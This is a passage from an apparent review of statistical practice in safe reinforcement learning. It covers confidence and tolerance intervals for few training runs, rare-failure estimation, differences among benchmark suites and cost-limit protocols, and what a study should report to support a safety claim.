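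The bootstrap, a popular way to calculate confidence intervals, gives intervals that are too narrow when there are only a few runs. It draws many new samples, with replacement, from the observed runs and records how much their mean varies. With three runs, one resample in 27 (about 3.7%) consists entirely of the lowest run, which is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts off at each end. The interval therefore stretches from the lowest run to the highest. If the true distribution is symmetric, all three runs fall on the same side of its mean a quarter of the time, so this "95%" interval contains the mean only 75% of the time.

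An average across training runs can hide a run that failed. On the harder goal task with a car, Keswani and colleagues report a mean normalised cost of 0.65 for FOCAL, with a standard deviation of 1.10 across three runs. The mean counts as safe because it is below the limit of 1. But costs can't be negative, so these figures are possible only if one run had a cost of about 1.9, almost twice the limit, and the other two had costs close to zero.

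The same reasoning applies to LSPC. Its normalised costs on two speed-limit tasks were 0.62 ± 1.07 and 0.45 ± 0.78, which imply that two runs on each task were near zero and the third was about 1.9 on the first task and 1.35 on the second. Both results count as safe, but a user who trained LSPC once would apparently have a substantial chance of getting an unsafe agent.

### What does a clean record show?

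Suppose an agent completes n independent test episodes without a violation. If its true violation probability is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Independent trials, none with a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation probability |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
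| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For large n, the bound is roughly 3/n. An agent with no violations in 20 test episodes could still violate its constraint in one episode out of seven. *REIN* (2026) applies the same formula to language models that fail every attempt at a problem. After 64 failures, the model's chance of success could still be as high as 4.6%.

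Keswani and colleagues tested three trained agents in 20 episodes each, a common design. FOCAL's cost rounded to zero on ten tasks. If all 60 episodes on a task were independent and had no unsafe steps, the bound would be 4.9%. But with a cost limit of 10, two unsafe steps across the 60 episodes could still round to a normalised cost of 0.00. If those steps fell in different episodes, the bound would be about 10%.

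A more serious problem is that the 60 episodes aren't fully independent, because each group of 20 shares a policy. For example, each training run might have a 20% chance of producing an agent that violates the constraint in every episode, and otherwise produce one that never does. Three runs would then all produce safe agents 51% of the time (0.8³), giving 60 episodes without a violation. If the episodes were independent, each with a 20% chance of a violation, 60 clean ones would occur less than twice in a million attempts.

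In this extreme case, the team has only three independent observations, and the bound is 63%. For real methods, the bound presumably lies between 4.9% and 63%, depending on how much their agents differ. For a claim about one particular agent, only its own 20 episodes count directly, and the bound is 14%.

*GzDRL* tested every saved policy on the same 20 fixed episodes, which makes the policies easier to compare. But if none of the 20 contains a particular hazard, testing more policies on them won't show how any policy handles it.

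A team can apply the same kind of bound to training runs. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) used 50 seeds and calculated an interval for the probability that a new seed would succeed. When all 50 succeeded, the interval was 92.9% to 100%, so the failure rate could still be as high as about one in 14, and few safety studies use close to 50 runs.

### Tail averages from a handful of episodes

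Measures of the worst episodes need more data than the mean because they use only a small share of the episodes. The CVaR of the worst 5% is calculated from just one episode if there are 20, and from about six if there are 128, as in *CRAX*.

Policy B has a cost of 100 in 5% of episodes and 0 in the rest, so its true CVaR over the worst 5% is 100. In 20 test episodes, there is a 36% chance that no bad episode occurs and the estimate is 0. The estimate averages 64, so it is too low as well as noisy. With 128 episodes and the worst six averaged, the estimate would typically be much closer to 100, but its average of 87 is still too low. A team that wants 100 episodes in the worst 5% needs 2,000 in total.

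Simulation studies can usually run this many episodes. *CRAX* trains each agent for 500 million steps, whereas 2,000 test episodes of 1,000 steps each take 2 million, or 0.4% as many. Extra training runs need far more computation, but a simulation study has little reason to stop at 20 test episodes per agent.

### The field's statistical advice

Much of the current advice goes back to Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They trained a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a statistical test gave a p-value of 0.0016. This grouping was one of 126 possible, so the experiment shows that five seeds can mislead but doesn't show how often this happens. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every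 paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

Henderson and colleagues recommended many runs, confidence intervals and significance tests, but didn't set a minimum number of seeds. They also objected to teams reporting only their best runs, which would be particularly misleading for safety. If half of all runs produce an unsafe agent, a team that trains ten agents and reports only the safest three has a 95% chance of reporting three safe agents.

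Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, tested this kind of problem on a larger scale by running each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games, then drawing smaller samples to see what a typical study would have reported. Median scores varied so much that reliable comparisons needed 50 to 100 runs, rather than the usual three to ten. They recommended reporting intervals instead of single numbers, and calculating the intervals by pooling runs from many tasks. Their pooled bootstrap intervals worked well with ten runs but were too narrow with three.

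They also recommended the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. This works well for comparing rewards across many games, because a few extreme scores can dominate an ordinary mean. It is a poor choice for safety because it drops the highest costs. If 16 agents have a cost of 10 and four have a cost of 200, the mean is 48, but the interquartile mean is 10.

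Patterson and colleagues make a similar objection. Some of their DQN agents learned to jump off a cliff immediately in every episode, and the researchers argue that removing such runs ignores the algorithm's shortcomings. They consider the interquartile mean most useful across collections of tasks, which is the use its inventors intended.

Other statistics that resist outliers have the same weakness. Flageat and colleagues illustrate unreliable policies with a robot that cooks a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs the other 15%. But they measure reliability by the median distance from the median score. If the superb breakfasts are all about equally good, this distance is close to zero, so the robot appears highly reliable.

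For safety, the most useful part of Patterson and colleagues' advice is probably the distinction between confidence intervals and tolerance intervals. A confidence interval describes uncertainty about the mean, and its width shrinks towards zero as researchers add runs. A tolerance interval covers a stated share of individual agents, such as 90%, with a stated confidence, and it stays wide if the agents differ. A method could have a mean cost reliably below the limit and still produce an unsafe agent in one run in five, which only the tolerance interval would reveal.

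The highest cost among n training runs gives a one-sided tolerance bound. With confidence 1 − 0.9ⁿ, it is at least as high as the cost of 90% of all agents that the training procedure could produce. That confidence is 27% with three runs and 65% with ten, and reaching 95% takes 29. Patterson and colleagues conclude that five runs are almost never enough for strong claims and that even 30 can be too few if the results are heavily skewed.

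They also warn that when a team tries many settings, the best one's score is partly due to luck, so the team should retrain that setting with new seeds and report only those runs.

This is now standard advice. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also argues for several seeds and bootstrap intervals, and calls reporting one seed "an anecdote" rather than evaluation. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* also reports how much performance varies between training runs, using a metric based on one from *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. Practice still varies a great deal. FOCAL used three runs, for example, while the study of automata learning used 50.

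### Estimating failures that are too rare to count

Counting failures to estimate their rate becomes impractical when they are very rare. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives the example of a Go2 robot that fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 simulated episodes. A team would need about 2,800 episodes to expect one failure and about 280,000 to expect 100. At this rate, a test of 50 episodes would have a 98% chance of showing no failures.

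The paper's remedy is importance sampling, which tests dangerous situations more often than they occur and then corrects for having done so. Each failure counts in proportion to

$$w=\frac{\text{probability of the situation in normal use}}{\text{probability of the situation in the test}}$$

For example, suppose 1% of rooms are crowded, and a robot fails in 20% of crowded rooms and never fails elsewhere. Its overall failure rate is 0.2%, so 1,000 ordinary tests would produce about two failures. If half of the 1,000 tests take place in crowded rooms instead, the team will see about 100 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated failure rate is still 100 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.2%, but it is far more precise than the estimate from ordinary tests.

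The method depends on knowing where failures happen. Suppose the robot also fails in 0.3% of uncrowded rooms, which raises the true failure rate to 0.5%. The 500 tests in uncrowded rooms have a 22% chance of showing no failure, in which case the team would still estimate about 0.2%. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this problem under-coverage. If the test rarely visits a region where failures matter, the few failures it finds there get very large weights, and the estimate becomes unstable or collapses.

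Another option is to measure how often a model fails under conditions that make failure more common, then extrapolate to normal conditions. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) does this for language models. In one case, it checks the projected rate against a direct count of 8 failures in 100,000 outputs, but that count is itself imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 16 failures per 100,000. The projection's error bands account for limited sampling, but not for the choice of starting point or the possibility that the true relationship is curved.

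These techniques reduce the number of test episodes needed but not the number of training runs. An estimate of 8 failures in 100,000 applies to the model the team tested, and retraining with a new seed could produce one that fails more often.

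## Have shared benchmarks solved the problem?

Shared benchmarks have made it much easier to test two methods on the same task. They have done less to standardise the cost limit, the risk measure and the code for each method, so two papers can use the same benchmark and still report results that can't be compared.

### From Safety Gym to CRAX

Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym in 2019 because papers used different environments and evaluation procedures, which made it hard to compare methods or identify the most promising ideas. They supplied 18 tasks with constraints and recommended a set of six for teams with little computing power.

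Ray and colleagues deliberately let users choose the cost limit and the form of the constraint. This is reasonable, since no single limit could suit every robot, but it means two teams can both use Safety Gym and disagree about what counts as safe. Safety Gym also made custom environments easier to produce, because it included a tool for assembling them from its robots, tasks and hazards.

Several other suites followed. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) describes Bullet-Safety-Gym as a variant of Safety Gym with more robots and tasks that runs on a different physics engine, PyBullet. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) built *safe-control-gym* to compare reinforcement learning with methods from control engineering, so it lets users specify constraints and apply the same disturbances repeatedly.

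Safety Gym relied on an interface to its physics simulator that received no updates after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaced that interface, added tasks, and released SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms. Much the same team wrote OmniSafe. *GUARD* (2023) combines customisable tasks with built-in algorithms. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced DSRL, which supplies recorded data for offline methods.

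| Suite | Tasks | Cost signal | Limit, risk measure and runs | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym, 2019 | 18 navigation tasks | Built in, 0 or 1 by default | User's choice; its own tests use mean cost, a limit of 25 and 3 seeds | CPO and two Lagrangian methods |
| safe-control-gym, 2021 | Balancing a pole on a cart, flying a quadrotor | User specifies the constraints | User's choice | Methods from control engineering and reinforcement learning |
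| Bullet-Safety-Gym, 2022 | Running and circling, with more robots | Built in | User's choice | Several constrained methods |
| Safety-Gymnasium with OmniSafe, 2023 | Navigation, speed limits, camera images, several agents at once | Built in | User's choice; its own tests use mean cost and a limit of 25 | 16 methods in SafePO, dozens in OmniSafe |
| GUARD, 2023 | Mainly robot locomotion | Built in, but users can tailor the tasks | User's choice | A wide range, built in |
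| DSRL, 2023 | 38 sets of recorded data | Recorded in the data | Mean cost, three limits, 3 seeds, 20 episodes | Seven offline methods |
| HASARD, 2025 | Six tasks in the Doom game engine | Built in, mostly graded by severity | User's choice | PPO and safe variants of it |
| SafeOR-Gym, 2025 | Nine industrial planning tasks | Built in, as penalties for breaking process rules | User's choice | Standard constrained methods |
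| CRAX, 2026 | Eight tasks at three levels of difficulty | Built in, partly graded by severity | User's choice; its own tests use mean cost, a limit of 25 and 10 seeds | Seven safe methods and PPO |

"User's choice" includes suites whose papers suggest a default, because users can change the default. Most of the suites standardise the tasks and the cost signal, and DSRL comes closest to standardising the rest.

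Even the tasks can change from one suite to its successor. Ji and colleagues say in their Safety-Gymnasium paper that they adjusted the physical parameters of Safety Gym's point and car robots to stop them from oscillating. This probably made the robots better for research, but it also means that point robot scores from 2019 and 2023 come from slightly different robots.

### A standard protocol with two sets of limits

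Under DSRL's protocol, researchers train each method at three cost limits and average the normalised costs. A method counts as safe if the average is below 1. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the limits as 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and 10, 20 and 40 for the others.

Keswani and colleagues state that they follow the standard DSRL protocol, but they use a single limit of 10 for Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 5 for the rest. To see how much this matters, take a policy that ignores the limit and has a mean cost of J. Its DSRL score on a Safety-Gymnasium task is

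$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{J}{20}+\frac{J}{40}+\frac{J}{80}\right)\approx\frac{J}{34.3}$$

so it passes with a mean cost of up to about 34. Under the protocol that Keswani and colleagues used, it passes only up to 10.

For example, for behaviour cloning on the level-1 goal task with a car, Liu and colleagues report a normalised cost of 0.33, which is well within the safe range, while Keswani and colleagues report 1.54, which is unsafe. Before normalisation, the mean costs were about 11 and 15. The two teams' agents behaved somewhat differently, but both would count as safe under Liu and colleagues' protocol and unsafe under Keswani and colleagues' protocol.

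Averaging over limits can also hide a failure. If a method has mean costs of 30, 32 and 32 when trained at limits of 20, 40 and 80, its normalised costs are 1.5, 0.8 and 0.4. The average is 0.9, so the method counts as safe although it exceeded the strictest limit by 50%.

The meaning of "normalised" also varies across suites. *GUARD* divides costs by those of TRPO, which has no cost limit, whereas DSRL divides by the limit. Suppose a policy has a mean cost of 30, the limit is 25, and an unconstrained agent has a mean cost of 100. The policy's normalised cost is 1.2 by DSRL's method and 0.3 by GUARD's. Ray and colleagues' normalised violation, which divides the policy's excess over the limit by the unconstrained agent's excess, would be 0.07.

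### The same algorithm in different code

Benchmarks usually include baselines so that teams don't have to write their own. This doesn't help when different versions of the same baseline behave differently, as they often do.

In their Safety-Gymnasium paper, Ji and colleagues compared SafePO with older code for four algorithms on ten tasks, with a cost limit of 25. The older code was OpenAI's for CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, and the original implementation for FOCOPS. In 14 of the 40 pairs of results, the mean cost was within the limit in one version and above it in the other. On the level-1 goal task with the point robot, for example, PPO-Lagrangian had a mean cost of about 19 in OpenAI's code and 38 in SafePO.

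Some of these disagreements probably come from chance, because the results are based on about three seeds. Others reflect how much the agent had learned. In OpenAI's code, TRPO-Lagrangian easily met the humanoid's speed limit, but its reward was 5% of unconstrained PPO's. In SafePO, it earned 72% of unconstrained PPO's reward but had more than twice the permitted cost.

The paper summarises the comparison as average normalised reward divided by average normalised cost. SafePO's PPO-Lagrangian is clearly better on this measure (0.64 against 0.41), but it met the cost limit on seven tasks, while the older version met it on eight. An agent can raise its ratio by lowering a cost that is already within the limit, so the ratio doesn't measure the stated aim of earning as much reward as possible within that limit.

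Libraries also give different results for algorithms without safety constraints. Ji and colleagues compared OmniSafe's version of ordinary PPO with those in two general-purpose libraries, Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3. OmniSafe's version scored highest with the ant robot (4,296, against 2,607 for Tianshou and 1,781 for Stable-Baselines3) and lowest with the half-cheetah robot (3,507, against 6,299 and 5,075). Stable-Baselines3 uses different settings for each robot, while OmniSafe uses the same settings for all of them. If a paper reports only that it compared its method with PPO, readers cannot tell which of these versions it used.

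OmniSafe was partly a response to the loss of a common reference. OpenAI had not maintained its baseline code since 2019, and the code depended on an obsolete version of TensorFlow. A shared library would remove much of this variation if everyone kept using it, but that requires ongoing maintenance.

### Which method wins on CRAX?

*CRAX* makes the broadest recent comparison, testing seven safe methods and ordinary PPO on eight tasks at three difficulty levels, for a total of 24 settings. A method passes a setting if its mean cost is below 25, and wins it if it has the highest reward among the methods that pass.

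No method dominated. The last column of the table shows how many settings each method would pass if costs up to 28 were acceptable.

| Method | How it handles cost | Wins | Settings passed | Passed at 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | Raises a penalty while the agent exceeds the limit | 8 | 17 | 22 |
| FOCOPS | Restricts each update to the policy | 6 | 20 | 23 |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and lowering cost | 3 | 14 | 21 |
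| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts a penalty up or down | 2 | 23 | 24 |
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| PPO-PID | Adjusts a penalty, with damping | 1 | 19 | 24 |
| PPO-Cost | Subtracts cost from reward | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| PPO-Sauté | Shows the agent its remaining budget | 1 | 6 | 6 |

PPO-Lagrangian was safe in 96% of settings but won only two, while P3O was safe in 71% and won eight. A user who mainly wants to stay within the limit would choose PPO-Lagrangian, and one who can discard unsafe agents after testing might prefer P3O.

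The methods are closer in safety than they appear from these percentages. P3O's seven failures had mean costs between 25.2 and 29.0, and PPO-Lagrangian's only failure had a mean cost of 25.3. At a threshold of 28, P3O would pass 22 settings and CRPO would pass 21 instead of 14. CRPO would also win five settings instead of three. PPO-Cost and PPO-Sauté would gain nothing, because most of their failures were far over the limit.

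Counting wins also gives every win the same weight. P3O earned a reward of 16.6 on the easiest version of a task in which a six-legged robot must walk without putting certain feet down. On the hardest version, none of the safe agents learned to walk, but P3O still won with a reward of 0.1 because no other method that passed scored above 0.0.

P3O did worse during training than its final scores suggest. CRAX compared it with PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and FOCOPS on the easiest level and measured how far each went over the cost limit, averaged over training. P3O had the largest excess on every task except one where agents run in a circle. On the humanoid's speed-limit task, its average excess was greater than the limit itself. For a robot that learns in the real world, this excess during training could matter more than the eight wins.

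### One setting changes the order

The main CRAX results use shared training settings, mostly taken from software for robots without safety constraints. CRAX then varied these settings one at a time on three tasks, with three seeds each. The most striking result came from PPO's "clip" setting, which limits how much each update can change the policy. The table shows the effect of lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 on the easiest block-pushing task.

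| Method | Reward at 0.3 | Reward at 0.1 | Mean cost at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 | 81.2 | 24.9 |
| PPO-PID | 31.4 | 81.4 | 25.1 |
| P3O | 34.0 | 82.1 | 25.9 |
| FOCOPS (does not use the setting) | 50.3 | – | – |

FOCOPS won all three levels of this task in the main comparison. With the lower clip setting, the other three methods beat it on the easiest level, although only PPO-Lagrangian's mean cost was strictly below 25. FOCOPS also improved with tuning, but its best reward in a separate, longer set of runs was 71.2, still lower than the other three methods' rewards.

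The change is unrelated to how the methods handle safety. From the main results alone, a reader might have concluded that FOCOPS has a better way of enforcing a constraint while pushing a block. Only the extra experiment showed that much of the difference came from a general setting that suited FOCOPS better.

Shared benchmarks standardise the task but not the effort put into tuning each method. This is a serious problem for papers that propose a method, because researchers usually know how to tune their own method better than the baselines.

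### Why build a custom environment?

General suites leave out most of the constraints that matter in particular industries. A power plant has to keep temperatures and pressures within bounds, and a hospital has to avoid dangerous combinations of drugs. Training a robot to avoid circles on a floor does little to test either kind of constraint. Ray and colleagues describe their environments as inspired by practical problems in robotics, not as exact simulations.

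Developers of later suites acknowledge similar gaps. Ji and colleagues say in their Safety-Gymnasium paper that they have not fully covered constraints that arise when people work alongside AI, and that results may not carry over to complex real-world uses. Liu and colleagues ask other researchers to contribute more varied data, ideally from the real world. SafeOR-Gym and the sepsis simulation by Wang, Kawano and colleagues fill two of these gaps, but both had to start as custom environments.

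A small custom task can also isolate the cause of a poor result. In McCarthy and colleagues' guard task, simple arithmetic shows whether the short path meets the limit, so a wrong choice is easy to recognise. By contrast, nobody knows the best possible policy for a Safety-Gymnasium task with random hazards, and a poor score could have many explanations.

The third argument is that a field can overfit to one suite by gradually favouring methods that happen to do well on its tasks. The CRAX results show how this could happen. The table sorts the 24 wins by type of task.

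| | FOCOPS | P3O | CRPO | PPO-Lagrangian | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation (9 settings) | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Locomotion (12 settings) | 0 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reaching with an arm (3 settings) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

FOCOPS would clearly win a suite with only navigation tasks, and P3O would clearly win one with only locomotion tasks. All 18 constrained tasks in Safety Gym involve navigation. If researchers had spent years keeping only the methods that worked best there, they might have discarded others that are better at making a robot walk safely. This is plausible, but the CRAX results don't show that it has happened.

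A team that builds a custom environment to test its own method can make choices that favour the method, perhaps without noticing, and no outside results exist to reveal the bias. The case for a custom environment is therefore strongest when the team has a specific reason to build one, such as a real constraint or a causal question, and no existing task would serve.

### What would a rigorous benchmark cost?

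Even a perfect shared suite would take a lot of compute to use properly. In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) estimated how many training runs it takes to rank algorithms reliably across many environments. They studied ordinary reinforcement learning without cost limits, using eight standard algorithms and 14 classic environments that need little compute.

They first ran every algorithm about 334,000 times on every environment and treated the results as the truth. They then drew 1,000 smaller samples of each size, from 10 to 1,000 runs per pair, and checked what a typical study would have concluded. Their overall score for algorithm i is

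$$y_i=\sum_{j}\sum_{k} q_{j,k}\,\mathbb{E}\left[g_j(X_{i,j},k)\right]$$

where X is the algorithm's performance on environment j, g rescales it relative to a reference algorithm k, and q is the weight given to that environment and reference.

The weight given to each environment matters because an algorithm can come first merely by doing well on the most heavily weighted ones. One option is to weight all environments equally. Another is to treat the choice as a game in which one player picks an algorithm and an opponent picks the weights that are worst for it. The game prevents an algorithm from winning only through favourable weights, but it makes the scores more uncertain.

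With 100 runs per pair, the average 95% confidence interval was 0.15 wide with equal weights and 0.18 with the opponent's weights, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1. Many of the algorithms' scores differed by less than that. Jordan and colleagues conclude that researchers should not trust bootstrap intervals from fewer than 100 runs per pair in general benchmarks, and that finding the best algorithm can take 1,000 or more unless one clearly dominates.

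These numbers depend on which methods are being compared. Jordan and colleagues compared many algorithms and applied a strict correction for multiple comparisons, which widens the confidence intervals. A team comparing two very different methods would need fewer runs. But safe reinforcement learning adds a second quantity to estimate, and Lagrangian methods push it towards the limit, where it is hardest to tell whether a method complies.

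Computing time rises in proportion to the number of runs. The full CRAX evaluation takes two weeks with ten seeds on one high-end graphics processor, so it would take about 20 weeks with 100 seeds and nearly four years with 1,000. On Safety-Gymnasium, 100 seeds would take close to ten years on the same hardware. Using several processors would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation.

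### Testing why a method works

Jordan and colleagues' main objection to benchmarks is that they show which algorithm did well but not why. They recommend also running controlled experiments that examine how an algorithm works, which they call scientific testing. In their survey of 144 non-theoretical reinforcement learning papers from NeurIPS 2022, a major AI conference, 91% included a benchmark comparison and 35% included such an experiment.

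Their own example concerns exploration, which is how an agent learns about unfamiliar situations. They used a small grid of four rooms with two goals, one 10 steps from the start and worth 5 points, the other 17 steps away and worth 10. They compared agents that receive a bonus for trying unfamiliar actions with agents that sometimes start an episode in a rarely visited square.

The researchers tested whether each technique improves the agent's decisions everywhere or only in the squares it usually visits. Because the grid is small, they could calculate the best achievable value of every square and measure how far each agent was from it. Over 100 runs, the agents that started in rarely visited squares improved across much more of the grid, but no agent came close to the best values. Neither result would have been visible in a table of final scores. The researchers had not expected the second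 result and suggest investigating it next.

A result from a tiny grid may not hold for a robot controlled by a neural network. Jordan and colleagues accept that neural networks add complications that need separate tests, so they would keep benchmarks as a check that an idea still works outside a controlled setting, but would make weaker claims about ranking from them.

Their proposal fits safety research well. For example, to test whether a method still stays within the limit when hazards are rare, researchers need an environment where they can change how rare the hazards are and nothing else. That will often be a custom environment. The test doesn't require a ranking of methods, but it does require enough runs to support its conclusion.

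### Using a custom environment and a shared suite together

One compromise is to publish a custom environment along with results for the same methods on a shared suite. The custom environment addresses the researchers' question, and the results on the shared suite let readers compare the methods with those in other papers.

One compromise is to use a custom task alongside a shared one. McCarthy and colleagues did this in 2025 with their guard task and the level-1 goal task from Safety-Gymnasium. But they changed the goal task, for example by shortening its episodes, so readers can't compare their scores with published ones.

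CRAX, from 2026, offers a more careful but narrower example. It closely matches its speed-limit task to the Safety-Gymnasium original, and training on both versions gives some evidence that the new software behaves sensibly, though only for that task.

Results on an unaltered shared task are most useful for checking the baselines. Suppose a team reports that PPO-Lagrangian exceeds the cost limit in its simulated hospital. If the same code performs normally on the shared task, a faulty implementation is a less likely explanation. But published results for PPO-Lagrangian vary widely, with mean costs on the point robot's level-1 goal task ranging from about 19 to 38 at the same limit. The check would therefore catch a badly broken baseline but probably miss a poorly tuned one.

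Computing time is less of a reason to skip this check than it used to be. One PPO run of 500 million steps on CRAX's reaching task takes 13 minutes on a high-end graphics processor, so ten seeds take a little over two hours. Adapting a specialised method to a suite with different observations and actions may take far longer. For some methods, such as those that schedule a chemical plant, a robot task may not be a meaningful test.

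A good score on a shared suite also does not rule out errors in a custom environment. The five defects that Moumni and colleagues found in their charging benchmark were in its simulation, reward and observation code, so their agents could have scored well on Safety-Gymnasium while the charging results were still wrong.

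## What should a study report?

A custom environment can be usable if the paper describes it fully, and even a shared benchmark doesn't help much if the paper leaves out the cost limit. Several groups have proposed what researchers should report. Most of their proposals cover the environment or the statistics, and none covers everything a reader needs to interpret the word "safe".

### What the existing proposals cover

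McFadden and colleagues ask authors to describe fully the four components that their review checked. The description of the state space should include how many numbers the agent receives and what each one means, and the description of the actions should include how each one relates to the real task. The description of the transitions should cover any randomness and the rules for ending an episode. The reward needs its complete formula, with a reason for each term. Authors should also discuss their simplifications and publish their code. Someone could rebuild an ordinary environment from this information, but the four components do not include a cost function.

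Villalobos-Arias and colleagues propose seven descriptors for each risk. The table includes the values they most often gave to hazard states, such as the areas the hazard-avoiding robot should stay out of.

| Descriptor | Meaning | Usual value for a hazard state |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who or what causes the risk | The environment |
| Target | Who or what suffers | The agent |
| Severity | How bad the worst result is | Medium: temporary damage |
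| Uncertainty | Whether knowledge alone is enough to avoid it | Yes, it is |
| Interference | Whether the agent can still reach its goal | Yes, at some loss |
| Frequency | How likely the bad result is when it can occur | Certain |
| Timing | When the harm shows | Immediately |

They also list 11 questions for designers, such as which situations the agent must avoid at all costs and whether its sensors are accurate. They acknowledge that they don't yet have a sound procedure for profiling risks. The descriptors would help a team argue for a particular cost limit, because severity and target both matter to that choice. But a robot that spends 10 steps per episode in hazards and one that spends 250 would have the same seven values.

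Moumni and colleagues turned the defects in their charging benchmark into eight checks on the code.

| Check | What a team should confirm |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | Two agents with the same seed face identical random events |
| Optional changes | Switching a change off also switches off its side effects |
| Units | A known input gives a reward term of the expected size |
| Event counts | One event that lasts many steps adds one to the count |
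| Documented sizes | The state has the same size in the paper, the code and the network |
| Objectives | All agents receive the same reward terms for the same event |
| Clean comparison | The version without a change matches a saved older version |
| Fixes | Each fix has its own quick test, and the checks then start again |

They say that at least four of these restate known practice. The check on objectives also lacks a numerical tolerance, so each team must choose its own. The check on event counts directly concerns safety, but a team can run it only after defining the cost. For example, adding 1 at every step is correct if the cost measures time in a hazard, but not if it counts collisions.

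NeurIPS requires a general 16-question checklist with every paper submitted for 2026 and rejects papers without one. Its questions cover training and test settings, error bars, computing resources and the versions of existing software. The checklist also calls for all the details needed to understand the results. In principle, these include a cost limit, but no question mentions costs, limits or risk measures.

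One of its guidelines would still have helped with FOCAL's normalised cost of 0.65 ± 1.10, a range that extends below zero. That guideline warns against symmetric error bars that include impossible values, such as negative error rates.

An older version of the checklist described in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) had an item for a clear definition of the measure or statistics behind the results. The 12-item checklist in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* covers safety more directly. It includes whether a project reports constraint violations, but not how the project defines them. The checklist is written as a short program that scores a project by the share of items it meets, so a project that never mentions violations can still score 92%.

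*Open RL Benchmark* (Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues, 2024) recommends that researchers share complete records of their training runs, not just the curves in their papers.

### A list for safety claims

The table combines these proposals into seven items. The last column is based on the disagreements between studies described in earlier sections, not on any of the proposals.

| Item | Already proposed | Also needed for a safety claim |
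|---|---|---|
| Environment and version | States, actions, transitions and reward (McFadden and colleagues); software versions (NeurIPS) | Every change to a public task |
| What earns a cost | Severity and target (Villalobos-Arias and colleagues); correct event counts (Moumni and colleagues) | Which events count, how much each costs, and what happens when two coincide |
| Risk measure | A clear definition of the statistics (Pineau and colleagues) | Whether it discounts costs, whether it applies to steps or episodes, and whether α is the size of the tail |
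| Cost limit | – | The number, the reason for it, and any different limit in training |
| Uncertainty allowance | Error bars and what they cover (NeurIPS) | The rule for calling a result safe, with any tolerance, margin or range of disturbances |
| Runs and episodes | At least five seeds (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*) | Test episodes per agent, and each agent's own mean cost |
| Raw data | Complete training records (Huang and colleagues) | The cost of every test episode, labelled by training run |

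The cost limit is the only item not based on a published proposal. An honest reason for a limit can be short. "We used 25 because earlier papers did" gives readers no reason to think 25 is acceptable in a real building, but it makes clear that nobody has claimed it is.

### The same result, reported twice

Suppose a team has tested a new method on the hazard-avoiding robot. All the results below are invented. A vague report might read:

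> The new method earns a return of 21.4 on the goal task and satisfies the safety constraint.

A complete report of the same experiment could read:

> The task is the unmodified level-1 goal task with the point robot in Safety-Gymnasium 1.0.0. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and each has a new layout. The cost is 1 for every step in a hazard and 0 otherwise, so hitting the vase adds no cost. The risk measure is the mean undiscounted cost per episode, with a limit of 25 in both training and testing. This limit matches earlier papers and does not represent an acceptable level of harm. The method counts as safe if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its mean cost across training runs is at most 25. The interval reflects random variation in training and testing, but not differences between the simulator and a real floor. The results come from ten seeds, with 10 million training steps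 each and 200 new test episodes for each final policy. They include every run, and all settings were final before these runs began. The mean return is 21.4 (95% interval 19.8 to 23.0) and the mean cost is 15.2 (10.4 to 20.0), so the method counts as safe. The ten agents' mean costs are 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 20 and 32. The code and the cost of every test step are public.

The second version is about 200 words longer. It also reports that one of the ten agents exceeded the limit, which many users would want to know. The vague version isn't false, but a reader would probably take it to mean that training with this method produces a safe robot every time.

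### Recomputing the result by another standard

A reader who prefers a different risk measure can calculate it from the published costs. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the 2,000 test episodes had only five different costs.

| Cost of the episode | 0 | 10 | 30 | 80 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of episodes | 900 | 600 | 360 | 120 | 20 |

The total cost is 30,400, which gives the mean of 15.2. To get the CVaR of the worst 5%, the reader averages the costs of the 100 costliest episodes, which are the 20 that cost 200 and 80 of the 120 that cost 80. The result is (20 × 200 + 80 × 80)/100 = 104.

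| Standard | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost at most 25 | 15.2 | Safe |
| Mean cost at most 10 | 15.2 | Not safe |
| At most 5% of episodes above 25 | 25% | Not safe |
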